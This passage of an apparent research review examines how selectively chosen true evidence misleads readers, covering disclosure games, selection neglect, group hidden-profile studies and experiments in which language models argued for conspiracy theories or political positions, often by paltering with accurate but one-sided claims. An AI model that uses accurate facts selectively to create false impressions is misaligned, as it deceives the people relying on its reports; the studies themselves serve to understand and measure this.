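| 1 | 50 | 100% | 3.61 | 10.0 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 3 | 63% | 2.27 | 5.2 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 10 | 95% | 3.24 | 5.3 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 50 | 97% | 3.54 | 12.1 | 0.15 | 0.39 |

In the grade, an A counts as 4, a B as 3, a C as 2, and a D or a missing ball as 1. Senders who filled their quota with randomly chosen balls would average 2.5.

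Senders mostly did what the theory predicts. When the pool was no larger than their quota, they left about a third of the quota empty. When they had ten or fifty balls to choose from, they selected which balls to show instead of leaving slots empty, so nearly every message was full and its grade was well above 2.5. Fifty-six percent of senders played in line with the equilibrium in at least 80% of the rounds that counted.

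When senders could show three balls out of fifty, about 17% of them showed their best balls only if the urn was red. If it was yellow, they often showed their worst balls instead. Farina and colleagues call these senders deception-averse. Their choices lowered their average earnings to about 51 points a round, compared with 65 for senders who always showed their best balls. They also made messages more informative than the theory predicts. In the treatment with one ball out of fifty, a perfect reader could have achieved a correlation of 0.38 with the true colour, compared with a predicted 0.06.

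Receivers understood that a larger pool called for more doubt. When they saw a single A, they put the probability of red at 82% if the sender had only one ball and at 64% if he had fifty. This adjustment was in the right direction and roughly the right size, but still too small. For messages of the same grade, a larger pool lowered guesses by 17 to 28 points, depending on the treatment, while the senders' actual behaviour justified cuts of 26 to 43 points. Receivers made about two-thirds of the necessary correction in three of the four comparisons, and about four-fifths in the other.

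In the same experiment, guesses were 10 to 15 points too high after silence (an empty message) in the treatments with no larger pool, and 5 to 12 points too high after a full message picked from a larger pool. In most comparisons, the two errors did not differ significantly. Selection still did more damage overall, because receivers saw selected evidence almost every time the pool was large but silence only about a third of the time. Farina and colleagues can account for the whole pattern by assuming that a fixed share of receivers take everything at face value and the rest reason correctly.

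Letting senders show three balls instead of one raised the correlation between guesses and the truth from 0.26 to 0.62 when the pool held ten balls, but brought no gain when it held fifty. So a longer AI report helps if it includes a sizeable share of the pool, and may not help at all if it doesn't. Requiring senders to use their whole quota, the usual remedy for concealment, would also achieve little with a large pool, because they already use all of it.

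Degan, Li and Xie (2023), in *An experimental investigation of persuasion through selective disclosure of evidence*, also found that decision-makers did not allow enough for a persuader's selection. Their participants faced either another person or a computer and decided whether to approve a project. Decision-makers still sometimes benefited from the persuader's manipulation of the evidence, as theory predicts. A persuader who uses private knowledge to select evidence can reveal some of that knowledge through the selection.

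### Evidence that never comes to mind

Receivers in the urn experiment may have fallen short because the correction is hard to work out, or because some never thought about the balls they could not see. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, designed an experiment at the University of Bonn to distinguish these explanations. The title names the mental shortcut he was looking for, and economists call the resulting error selection neglect.

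A computer draws six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, each equally likely on every draw, and the participant has to estimate the average of the six. She sees one of them and says whether she thinks the average is above or below 100. The computer then shows her every remaining number on the side she chose, adding numbers from the other side if there are fewer than three. She knows this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting. So if she chose "above", every number still hidden is below 100, and her best estimate for each of those is 70.

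In one task, participants saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130, while two more numbers were hidden. Counting each hidden number as 70 gives the right answer, 110, but the median answer was 120. A control group got the same information with a 70 shown in place of each hidden number. Its median answer was 110, so the arithmetic was evidently not too hard.

Enke scores each answer on a scale from 0, for the correct estimate, to 1, for simply averaging the visible numbers. The mean score was about 0.5, but few people consistently gave answers near the middle. Of the 224 participants in the main treatment and two variants, 150 were not approximately rational, and 51 of those (about 23% of all participants) ignored the hidden numbers completely or almost completely. Roughly half of the participants followed a stable rule from task to task, and 87% of these scored exactly 0 or exactly 1.

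Several treatments suggest that many people had not thought about the hidden numbers. In one, the computer chose at random which numbers to show, so there was no slant to correct for, and a similar share of participants still averaged the numbers they saw. In another, a one-line hint to pay attention to the hidden numbers cut the mean score from 0.50 to 0.30 and the median from 0.50 to 0.10. Such a hint would not help people whose only difficulty was the calculation.

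Harder arithmetic with the visible numbers also made neglect worse. In two treatments, any hidden number in the tasks that counted had to be a 70, so correcting for it took the same small step in both. The visible high numbers were all 130 in one treatment and awkward values such as 104, 128 and 148 in the other. Neglect was 0.2 to 0.3 higher with the awkward numbers. Enke infers that effort spent on the visible material left less attention for the rest. Checking citations one by one also takes effort spent on visible material, so it may have the same effect, but this experiment did not test that.

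Neither feedback nor other people's answers did much to reduce participants' neglect of selection. Participants who first solved six practice tasks, two at a time, and learned the true averages after each pair showed no less neglect afterwards. In an earlier version of the experiment, each participant could see the estimates of two others who had received the same selected information, and most kept their own estimates.

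A sample can also mislead when nobody chose it to persuade. In *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024), participants in an investment game learned from the results of other people's investments. These results are a biased sample because people invest in projects that look promising, and nobody sees how the rejected projects would have done. The experiment found strong evidence of selection neglect. The bias was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated, presumably because they chose better projects and so had better results. It was milder when the investors' information was more alike.

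Published studies of school hours may have the same slant. If the districts that moved to a later start were mainly those with spare buses and willing parents, their results would be better than an ordinary district could expect. An AI tool that reported every one of those studies would still give the committee too hopeful a picture.

### What vigilance requires

Fang, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, ask what a reader has to do to resist true but selected statements. Their example is an investigator, paid by a drug company, who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. They model two listeners who both follow Bayes' rule, a credulous one who assumes that the speaker means to inform and a vigilant one who considers that the speaker may have an agenda.

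The credulous listener learns quickly from a cooperative speaker but is easy to mislead. The vigilant listener needs more evidence but gets closer to the truth even when the speaker only wants to persuade. She does this by considering what else the speaker could have said. An investigator with a good trial would have said that most patients improved, so "some" is a bad sign. Barnett and colleagues (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, model the same kind of reasoning, with a parameter for how strongly the speaker wants to persuade. A speaker who must stay truthful but whose case is false tends to make weaker statements, so a weak argument from a motivated speaker can be evidence against his claim.

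Fang and colleagues' results come from simulated listeners, so they show what a correction would involve rather than how many people make it. They also show a drawback of correcting, which is that a committee that treats every tool as a persuader will be slow to learn from an honest one. A reader also needs some idea of what a stronger statement would look like to notice that the one given is weaker than it might have been. That is easy with "some" and "most" but hard with six findings on school hours.

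### How sceptical readers are

In these experiments, people on average corrected too little for selected or missing evidence, even when they knew that somebody had selected it. The size of the error varied. As a rough comparison, receivers in the urn experiment made between 64% and 80% of the correction they should have made, and Enke's participants made about half. In the number game, if a guess of 3 after silence counts as no correction, receivers made about 62% of the correction with one number and 37% with two.

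The studies also differ on whether people learn. As Farina and Leccese recount, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran the one-number game with continual feedback and had players switch between the two roles, and disclosure became almost complete. Feedback on six practice tasks did not help Enke's participants. In the urn experiment, receivers in many treatments grew more sceptical over the rounds but were still too trusting after fifteen rounds of feedback. Long practice probably helps, especially for someone who has played the sender. But a committee deciding about school hours gets no such practice, because it decides once and nobody shows it afterwards what the report left out.

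Other research gives a more favourable picture of human judgement. *Under the Influence* (2026), a paper on how AI agents handle advice, cites work by Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths in which people's vigilance towards advisers came close to an optimal Bayesian model. It also cites later work by Fang and colleagues in which listeners were not vigilant enough towards inferences that a speaker could exploit. Both findings may be right, since a person can discount advice from someone on commission without asking which facts the adviser chose to leave out.

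When a group votes, how the correction is spread among its members matters more than the average correction. In the committee's Bayes' rule calculation, a member who takes the report at face value puts the chance that the later start works at 92%, and one who corrects fully for the tool's rule puts it at 53%. Suppose members will vote for the change only if they are at least 75% sure. If everyone made half the correction, each would put the chance at about 72% and the proposal would fail unanimously. If half of them corrected fully and the other half not at all, the vote would be tied. Enke's results look more like the second case, as does the mixture of naive and careful receivers that Farina and colleagues propose.

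It is hard to say how far these results apply to readers of real reports. Participants in these laboratories knew the odds, the size of the pool and the rule or incentives behind what they saw. Farina and colleagues gave participants this information so that errors could not come from wrong beliefs about the size of the pool. Their results therefore show that many people fail to correct fully even when they have all the information they need. The committee has much less information. Its tool also writes in a neutral tone, with no sign that anyone profits from the answer, so a reader has little reason to be vigilant. Enke expects correcting for selection to be much harder outside the laboratory than in his deliberately simple tasks.

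On the other hand, a missing finding has a subject, unlike a missing ball. A member whose children ride the bus will notice that the report leaves out buses, and her question about it may have the same effect on the committee as Enke's hint had on his participants. Committees also have more time than the 48 seconds Enke's participants spent on a typical task, and more at stake than a few euros.

This protection works only when a whole topic is missing. Suppose the report cites one favourable study on attendance and leaves out three unfavourable ones. Attendance is covered, with an accurate citation, so no parent would think to ask where it was. A parent is then in much the same position as a participant in the urn experiment, except that she doesn't know how many studies there were.

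## Experiments with AI systems that persuade using accurate statements

The laboratory games presented balls and numbers without commentary, but an AI tool can explain what its findings mean, answer a reader's doubts and choose facts to suit what she has just said. In the experiment closest to the committee's situation, researchers told a language model to argue for conspiracy theories using only accurate claims.

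Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, ran four online studies with 3,996 US adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated its truth from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Only those whose rating fell between 25 and 75 went on to exchange messages with a chatbot. The researchers had randomly assigned the chatbot to argue either that the theory was true or that it was false. Participants then rated the theory again. In the first three studies, the median conversation lasted between five and six minutes.

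Studies 1 and 2 used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had permission to invent evidence. Study 1 (1,092 people) used a version that the researchers' partners had retrained to remove nearly all its safeguards, while Study 2 (814 people) used the standard version. When the chatbot argued for the theory, belief rose by 13.7 points in Study 1 and 11.9 in Study 2. When it argued against the theory, belief fell by 12.1 and 12.9 points, respectively. On average, the model was about as good at spreading these theories as at countering them. Participants in Study 1 also rated the chatbot arguing for the theory and the one arguing against it as about equally unbiased.

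### What the accuracy instruction changed

In Study 3 (818 people), Costello and colleagues again used the standard GPT-4o but no longer permitted it to invent evidence. They told it to always use accurate and truthful arguments, and to aim for both accuracy and persuasion. When it argued for the theory, belief still rose by 4.55 points (95% confidence interval 2.51 to 6.58), compared with 11.9 points in Study 2.

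Belief fell partly because the model declined to argue for the theory in 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to do so. The researchers read 60 such conversations and found that the model had often begun to present accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. In these conversations, belief fell by 14.4 points on average.

For the overall average to be 4.55, the other 85.2% of conversations must have raised belief by about 7.8 points. This fits the researchers' own finding that conversations where the model complied kept 64% of the effect from Study 2. Of the total fall of 7.35 points, a little over 4 therefore came from weaker persuasion when the model did argue the case, and a little over 3 came from the model declining to argue it. On this arithmetic, the model changing sides accounts for slightly less than half of the fall, although Costello and colleagues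 attribute the fall largely to it.

The 7.8 points may overstate how much accurate claims could raise belief in an average theory. The model may have declined mostly on theories with little true material in their favour, leaving the easier cases. To allow for this, the researchers compared the conversations in which the model agreed to argue for a theory with only those opposing conversations in which it would also have agreed to do so. Arguing for the theory then moved belief 3.09 points less than arguing against it, with a confidence interval that only just excludes zero (0.06 to 6.12).

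Costello and colleagues also looked at the quarter of supporting conversations with the most accurate claims in each study. Belief rose by 10.7 points in these conversations in Study 1, 11.5 in Study 2 and 5.12 in Study 3. In Studies 2 and 3, they were about as persuasive as the average supporting conversation, which suggests that false claims did not account for most of the persuasion. The smaller rise in Study 3 than in Study 2 suggests that the instruction changed more than the accuracy of the claims. It may have made the model more cautious in tone, for example, although the researchers did not test this.

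### Local and global truth

Costello and colleagues distinguish local truth from global truth to describe how accurate claims can support a false belief. An argument's local truth depends on whether each claim in it is true, and its global truth depends on whether its conclusion is true. They suggest that the two may be only weakly related.

Checking items one by one tests whether each is true. All six findings in the committee's report pass this check, but based on the full pool of findings, the later start has only a 16% chance of working.

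The researchers call the model's behaviour in Study 3 paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. They name three ways of doing it: emphasising suggestive facts, leaving out necessary context, and placing true claims side by side so that they imply something false. A report on school hours could do the third by saying: "The district moved to a later start in September. By the following June, attendance was four points higher." A checker who looked up both dates and the attendance figures would find no error. But a bus route that opened the same year might explain the rise, and she would learn about it only if she read more of the study or knew the district.

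A one-sided argument can also lead to a true conclusion. The chatbots that argued against conspiracy theories also had instructions to take one side, and their participants usually ended up closer to the truth. Judging a report by whether its conclusion is true is therefore different from judging it by whether it is complete or balanced. A reader who checks only the individual items can't tell whether a slanted report's conclusion is true.

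Corrections are harder to design when the misleading statements are true. After the supporting conversations, participants learned that the chatbot had probably misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted the first one's false claims. In Study 1, this lowered belief by 17.7 points, to below its starting level. The committee's report has no false claims to rebut, so a correction would have to supply the missing findings, which someone would first have to identify.

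### How far Study 3 isolates selection

About 5.9% of the model's claims were still false under the accuracy instruction. A conversation typically contained 10 to 20 checkable claims in support of the assigned side, or about one false claim per conversation. If the errors were randomly distributed, about 60% of conversations with 15 such claims would contain at least one (1 − 0.941¹⁵ ≈ 0.60). Some of the 4.55 points may therefore come from false claims that checking each item would have caught.

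The researchers also used an AI system to check the facts. It had live web access, and its ratings had agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers in earlier work. The researchers counted a claim as false if it scored below 40 out of 100. Such a checker may pass a claim whose wording is accurate but whose implication is unsupported. The researchers also decided on their analyses of the most accurate conversations after seeing the data. A conversation's accuracy may depend on the theory and on the participant, and either could also affect how much the participant's belief changed.

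The comparison between Studies 2 and 3 has weaknesses too. Costello and colleagues did not preregister Study 3 separately, so they label all its results exploratory. They recruited the two samples separately, and the average age was 59 in Study 2 and 48 in Study 3. The new instructions also changed two things at once, withdrawing permission to invent evidence and adding a demand for accuracy.

Study 3 also had no group that received a fair selection of accurate claims. Its participants heard true facts from a fluent advocate who responded to their own reasons for belief and doubt. The 4.55 points are the combined effect of the facts and the advocacy, and the study can't show how much comes from the choice of facts.

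### The case for requiring accuracy

The same results are also encouraging. Costello and colleagues gave a one-paragraph instruction that concerned only accuracy, and it removed about 62% of the increase in belief without measurably weakening the arguments against the theories. The two sides had been evenly matched in Studies 1 and 2, but in Study 3 the side arguing against the theory had a clear advantage.

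A plausible reason for this is that a false theory has few true facts in its favour, so an advocate who can't invent facts soon runs short. If so, a group that checked every citation would deny anyone arguing for a false conclusion much of the material they would otherwise use, even if the group never looked for omissions.

The fourth study, with 1,272 people, suggests that developers can build similar behaviour into a model. Costello and colleagues tested four newer models with the developers' usual safeguards and again gave them permission to invent evidence. The table shows what happened when they told each model to argue for the conspiracy theory:

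| Model (developer) | Conversations in which it complied | Supporting claims that were false | Average change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, and both its overall argument and nearly all of its individual claims were accurate. Among the other three models, the one with the fewest false claims raised belief in the theory the most. Three models that differ in many ways can't establish a pattern, but there is no sign in these figures that models with more false claims were more persuasive.

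None of these four models received the accuracy instruction. A more capable model might find more true facts that suit a false theory, or it might decline more often, and Study 4 cannot show which. Participants were less willing to pass on a conspiracy theory than to believe it. When Claude Opus 4.6 argued for a theory, the share of participants willing to post in favour of it rose by 8.8 percentage points, which was not quite statistically significant. Across all four models, the share willing to post against a theory rose by 22.2 points after conversations against it.

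How well the accuracy requirement protects a group probably depends on how much true material each side has. There is very little for the claim that the moon landings were faked. But eight of the twenty findings on the later school start are favourable, so a tool that needs six can supply them without inventing any or changing sides. A vendor who wanted a favourable report could also discard any draft in which the model declined and ask again. That would leave only the compliant conversations, in which belief rose by about 7.8 points. The accuracy requirement is worth having, but it probably protects a group least on questions with real evidence on both sides, and committees exist largely to decide such questions.

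### Facts and falsehoods in political persuasion

Political questions usually have true facts on both sides, and inaccuracy appears to add little to persuasion on these questions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. They told each model which position to argue for and which of eight strategies to use, such as storytelling, moral appeals, or presenting facts and evidence. They used an AI system to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, after comparing a sample of its ratings with professional fact-checkers' ratings.

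Presenting facts and evidence was the most persuasive strategy, moving opinions by 10.6 percentage points on average, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Strategies that produced more checkable claims also tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points for each additional claim. The researchers estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the conditions they tested.

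Raters judged 81% of the claims accurate, but the more persuasive settings were often less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. To test whether false claims made models more persuasive, they told Llama-3.1-405B to use fabricated information. It was no more persuasive than when it was told to use facts. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims were not associated with greater persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. They conclude that the inaccuracy may be a by-product of producing so many claims.

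The fabrication test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only about 2.5 percentage points. A model that invented most of its evidence might have been more persuasive. Still, the results fit the idea that people respond to the number of relevant-looking claims and can't tell during a conversation which are true. *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, a Science News article, describes similar results from a study of voters in three countries. Chatbots that supplied factual claims were the most persuasive, and they were equally persuasive whether or not the claims were true.

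Ethan Porter of George Washington University, commenting on the political studies for Scientific American, said that people do not reject facts merely because the facts conflict with their beliefs. Adina Roskies, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, told the magazine she was encouraged that evidence persuades better than emotion, but warned that apparent facts sway people whether or not they are accurate. If people respond to the facts they are shown, whoever chooses those facts has considerable influence, even without lying.

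Every persuading model in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues argued for one side, and no participant received a balanced set of facts for comparison. Political opinions also have no correct answer to measure errors against, and a person who learns new facts may be right to change her mind. To show that the selection of facts misled people, a study would have to show that their opinions changed more than they would have if they had seen all the relevant facts.

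The committee would read a report instead of having a conversation. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive than 200-word messages from the same models, but the messages still moved opinions by about 7 points. For conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later, so a view formed from an AI's argument can last until a vote weeks away.

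### One-sided summaries of the same search results

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating selection. In the study, 2,004 adults in the United States saw a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page on a topic had the same twelve results in random order. Four described benefits, four described harms, and four were neutral.

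About a fifth of the participants saw only the twelve results. The others also saw a summary of about 100 words, which GPT-4o had written from those results under instructions to emphasise either the benefits or the harms. The summaries added no information to the page, so the groups differed only in whether they saw a summary and which results it repeated.

On a six-point scale, a summary of the benefits made participants' attitudes 0.38 points more favourable than no summary did, and a summary of the harms made them 0.40 points less favourable. Each shift is modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation. But the participants had the unmentioned results on the same page, and those results were evenly split. The twelve unfavourable findings on school hours appear nowhere in the committee's report, so committee members can't correct the slant by reading further.

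The summaries had weaker effects on people's intentions and policy support. Summaries of the harms shifted both by about 0.35 points, while summaries of the benefits had no clear effect on either. Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than those in the middle, mainly when they described harms. Summaries of benefits had the most influence on people who knew little about the topic.

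Xu and colleagues found no difference in how much people trusted the two kinds of summary. They did not test a balanced summary, so they could not tell whether people trusted one-sided summaries less. Some of the material contained factual errors, which the researchers explained to participants afterwards. People without a summary could have read the same errors, because the summaries drew only on the search results. But a summary may have made an error more prominent, so the experiment does not show the effect of selecting from wholly accurate items. Participants also could not open the search results, and most finished the study in less than five minutes.

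### Warning readers about the persuader

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) studied how chatbots talk people out of conspiracy theories they already believe, changing one feature of the conversation at a time. Telling participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, which would be a simple safeguard against AI persuasion, did not noticeably reduce its effect. Neither did presenting the conversation as a debate or halving the length of the replies. Only forbidding the chatbot to use evidence and reasoned argument made it much less persuasive.

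In that experiment it was good that people did not discount the evidence, because the chatbot was arguing against conspiracy theories. But the result also suggests that people may take evidence at face value even when they know the speaker's aim. Participants in the urn experiment also knew that senders wanted to influence them, and on average they corrected too little.

Warnings about a tool's honesty can have more effect. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, an experiment published in 2026 with 2,144 participants, used a chatbot that corrected common misconceptions. Without a warning, the chatbot lowered agreement with the misconception by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. When participants first read a strong message that the chatbot was politically biased, it lowered agreement by 0.86 points, more than a quarter less. A general warning makes people trust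 a tool less even when it is right, and doesn't help them estimate which findings it has left out.

Experience may not help much either. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a chatbot. Some chatbots had argued for the wrong answer every time. When people never learned the correct answers, these chatbots persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for chatbots that had always been right. People who received the correct answer after each conversation learned to tell the two apart, but the school committee gets no such feedback.

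Jones and colleagues also had raters check the conversations for misleading statements. The raters found false statements in 51% of the conversations with chatbots and technically true but misleading statements in 37%. The misleading true statements were associated with a higher chance of persuasion. However, the raters often disagreed about which statements counted as misleading but true, so paltering can be hard to identify even for people who are looking for it.

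### An experiment still to be done

Several researchers now treat misleading selection as a form of deception separate from lying. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of AI agents that must balance honesty against confidentiality and finishing a task, counts an agent as deceptive if it makes only true statements but gives a substitute for its real reason. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) classifies selective evidence as "pragmatic distortion", alongside fabrication and omission. These categories describe what a model does, but measuring its effect on readers requires a different kind of experiment.

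Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, gave 304 people AI answers that differed in how many facts and citations they contained and how confident they sounded. Detailed answers with moderate confidence changed beliefs the most. The experiment did not vary whether an answer left out the evidence against its conclusion.

A direct test would start with a pool of findings that fact-checkers had verified, such as the committee's twenty. One group would read all twenty, another would read a sample with the same proportions as the pool, and a third would read six favourable findings. The wording, length and tone would be as similar as possible, and none of the groups would talk to a chatbot. The difference between the first and third groups' beliefs would measure the effect of selection, without false claims confounding it.

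Half of each group could also check the citations before answering. If checking the six favourable findings made people more confident that the later start would work, it would be making selected evidence more persuasive. If it made them less confident, it would be prompting them to think about what was missing, much as a one-line hint did for Enke's participants.

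## Experiments on groups that decide from shared evidence

The school committee will talk before it votes, and discussion might protect it from omissions that would mislead any one reader alone, because its members know different things. One has children who ride the bus, and another sat on the committee the last time the district changed its hours. If each of nine members independently has a 10% chance of noticing that the report omits bus costs, at least one of them will notice about 61% of the time (1 − 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.61).

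That member must then raise the point, and the others must give it proper weight. Psychologists have studied both steps since the 1980s, using groups in which each member holds only part of the evidence.

### Facts that only one member holds

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) introduced the task that psychologists now call a hidden profile. A group chooses among several options, and its members can identify the best one only by pooling facts that each holds alone. In the paper's simplest illustration, three members choose between options A and B. Seven facts favour A and four favour B, and all eleven are equally convincing.

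| Member | Facts for A | Facts for B | Option the facts favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B, by 4 to 3 |
| Y | a1, a4, a5 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B, by 4 to 3 |
| Z | a1, a6, a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B, by 4 to 3 |
| All three together | a1 to a7 | b1 to b4 | A, by 7 to 4 |

A thorough discussion would correct this, because each member can offer two facts for A that the others have never seen, and nobody has any new facts for B.

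In the experiment, students in groups of four chose a student body president from three invented candidates. Candidate A had eight positive attributes, B and C had four each, and all three had four negative ones. Every member of some groups read all the attributes, while members of the other groups each read only two of A's eight positive attributes, though together they had all eight. The researchers warned everyone that their descriptions might be incomplete and that other members might know more. They collected the descriptions beforehand, so the groups relied on memory during the discussion.

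Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the other 38 groups. Discussion mostly increased support for whichever option the members' reading had favoured. Among the fully informed, 67% of individuals preferred A before the discussion and 85% afterwards. In one version of the task with divided information, support for B rose from 61% to 75%. After talking, members of groups with divided information remembered more of the winner's good points, which most of them had already read, but not significantly more of its bad points, which their colleagues could have told them.

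Stasser and Titus explain this with a model of how facts enter a discussion. People tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer, and a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. If each member of a four-person group has a 40% chance of mentioning a fact they know, a fact that all four know comes up 87% of the time (1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.87), while a fact that only one knows comes up 40% of the time.

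Seven groups with divided information did choose A, and each happened to start with at least two members who preferred it. Seven groups is a small sample, and preferring a candidate is different from noticing a gap in a report. But if a doubter on the school committee also needs an ally, at least two members have to notice the missing bus costs. The chance of that is about 23%, compared with 61% for at least one member noticing.

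Later work has repeated the basic result many times. Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled 65 hidden profile studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, draw on the meta-analysis's review of 24 studies. Groups in those studies were substantially more likely to choose correctly when every member had all the information from the start. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked three-person groups to decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more time discussing facts that everyone knew, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much they discussed facts known to a single member.

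That last result is discouraging for a committee that shares one AI report. All its members hold the same six findings, so none can tell the others anything new from the report. In a hidden profile, the members together hold all the facts. If we delete a2 to a7 from the table, however, each member has one fact for A and four for B, and discussion cannot recover the other six. The committee can fill gaps only with what its members know from elsewhere.

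### Two AI facilitators

An AI system could help a group bring out that outside knowledge. Two experiments used a language model as a facilitator in hidden profile discussions and got different results.

Alsobay and colleagues recruited 1,475 people and formed 281 groups of five decision-makers. Each group had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Each member received 14 or 15 of thirty facts. The full set favoured Eldoron, but every member's own set made Myloria look best. Each group worked either without help, with a single message urging members to share what they knew, with a human facilitator, or with the model GPT-4o as facilitator.

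Groups with the AI facilitator brought up about 2.9 more of the thirty facts than groups without help. The AI seems to have helped mainly by drawing in quiet people. It addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for human facilitators, and the share of groups in which everyone contributed a new fact rose from 39% to 61%. The decisions did not improve. Among groups without help, 31% chose Eldoron, compared with 21% of those that saw the message, 30% of those with a human facilitator and 23% of those with the AI. These differences were well within what chance would produce (p = 0.42).

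Many groups had enough information to choose better than they did. The researchers scored each city as the number of good facts mentioned in the discussion minus the number of bad ones. By that score, Eldoron was ahead in 63% of the groups with the AI facilitator, yet only 23% of them chose it. The groups' choices also followed Myloria's score more closely than the scores of the other two cities, perhaps because everyone had liked Myloria at the start.

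First impressions can have this effect even without a group. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) gave people partial information about job candidates, then a written discussion that contained all the facts. Participants still hardly ever solved the hidden profile. If committee members read the six favourable findings first, they may give less weight to the missing twelve when somebody supplies them later.

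Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had better results in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. Their 138 groups of three chose among candidates for a faculty job. Each candidate had ratings on ten attributes, such as citations and teaching, and the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. Everyone saw the ratings on four attributes, and each member also saw two that the others didn't. A third of the groups worked without help, a third shared one AI facilitator, and in the last third, each member had a private one. All three members voted for the best candidate in 32.6% of the groups without help and in 56.5% of the groups in each AI condition.

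| | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| When it spoke | Every 90 seconds, and when a member addressed it | When it judged that a message would help |
| What it did | Drew out members and kept a tally of pros and cons | Summarised, prompted quiet members, or argued for a rival candidate |
| What it could see | The chat, members' names and the time left | The chat and the names of attributes, but no ratings until a member mentioned them |
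| Members' own information | Favoured the same wrong city for everyone | Favoured a different candidate for each member |
| Best option chosen without help | 31% (by a majority) | 32.6% (unanimously) |
| Best option chosen with AI | 23% | 56.5% |

The facilitators differed in how much they could detect about omissions. GPT-4o could detect that a member had been silent, but it had no information about what she knew. The shared facilitator in the hiring task had a list of all ten attributes and who held each one, so it could detect that nobody had mentioned funding and identify whom to ask. Groups with that facilitator brought up an average of 2.3 of the best candidate's six privately held ratings, compared with 1.7 in groups without help. In the private version, each member's facilitator had only the names of the public attributes and of that member's two private ones. Those groups brought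 up 1.9, not a significant increase over groups without help, but they decided just as well as groups with the shared facilitator. The list may therefore have helped members share facts, but it can't fully explain the better decisions.

The members' initial preferences are another likely reason. Three people who each prefer a different candidate have to discuss their reasons. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues studied 135 three-person groups and concluded that disagreement before the discussion improves decisions. Stasser and Titus found no such benefit when they split their groups' initial preferences between two inferior candidates, so the evidence is mixed. The school committee resembles the groups that chose a city in this respect, since all its members have read the same six favourable findings.

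The gain in the hiring task also has a less reassuring side. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if its vote was unanimous, and the AI facilitators made unanimous votes of every kind more common. The odds ratios in their paper match the following counts:

| Groups of three | Unanimous votes (of 46 groups) | Unanimous for the best candidate | Unanimous for a worse one | Share of unanimous votes that were right |
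|---|---|---|---|---|
| No facilitator | 23 | 15 | 8 | 65% |
| Private facilitators | 37 | 26 | 11 | 70% |
| Shared facilitator | 38 | 26 | 12 | 68% |

The facilitators made agreement much more common but changed its accuracy very little. If the unanimous groups with AI had been right only as often as the unanimous groups without it, about 53% of all groups with AI would have unanimously chosen the best candidate, compared with the actual 56.5%. More frequent agreement therefore accounts for most of the increase. This comparison may underestimate the facilitators' effect on accuracy, since groups that need help to agree may have harder discussions.

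The paper reports a similar pattern in groups where, by the end, at most one member had seen enough ratings to single out the best candidate. These groups still agreed on that candidate 45% of the time with an AI facilitator and 21% without one. In the hiring task, reaching agreement with limited knowledge usually turned out well. But a facilitator that helps a committee agree on a decision based on six selected findings could make it easier to agree on the wrong one.

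### Nine readers of one report

The usual argument for letting a committee decide is that its members make different mistakes. Suppose each of nine members has a 65% chance of being right using her own evidence. If their errors are independent, a majority vote has about an 83% chance of being right (the sum of C(9, k) × 0.65ᵏ × 0.35⁹⁻ᵏ from k = 5 to k = 9). The mathematician Condorcet made this argument for majority voting in the eighteenth century.

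If all nine instead follow the same report, they are all right or all wrong together. If the report supports the correct answer 65% of the time, the committee is right 65% of the time, no more often than a single member following it would be.

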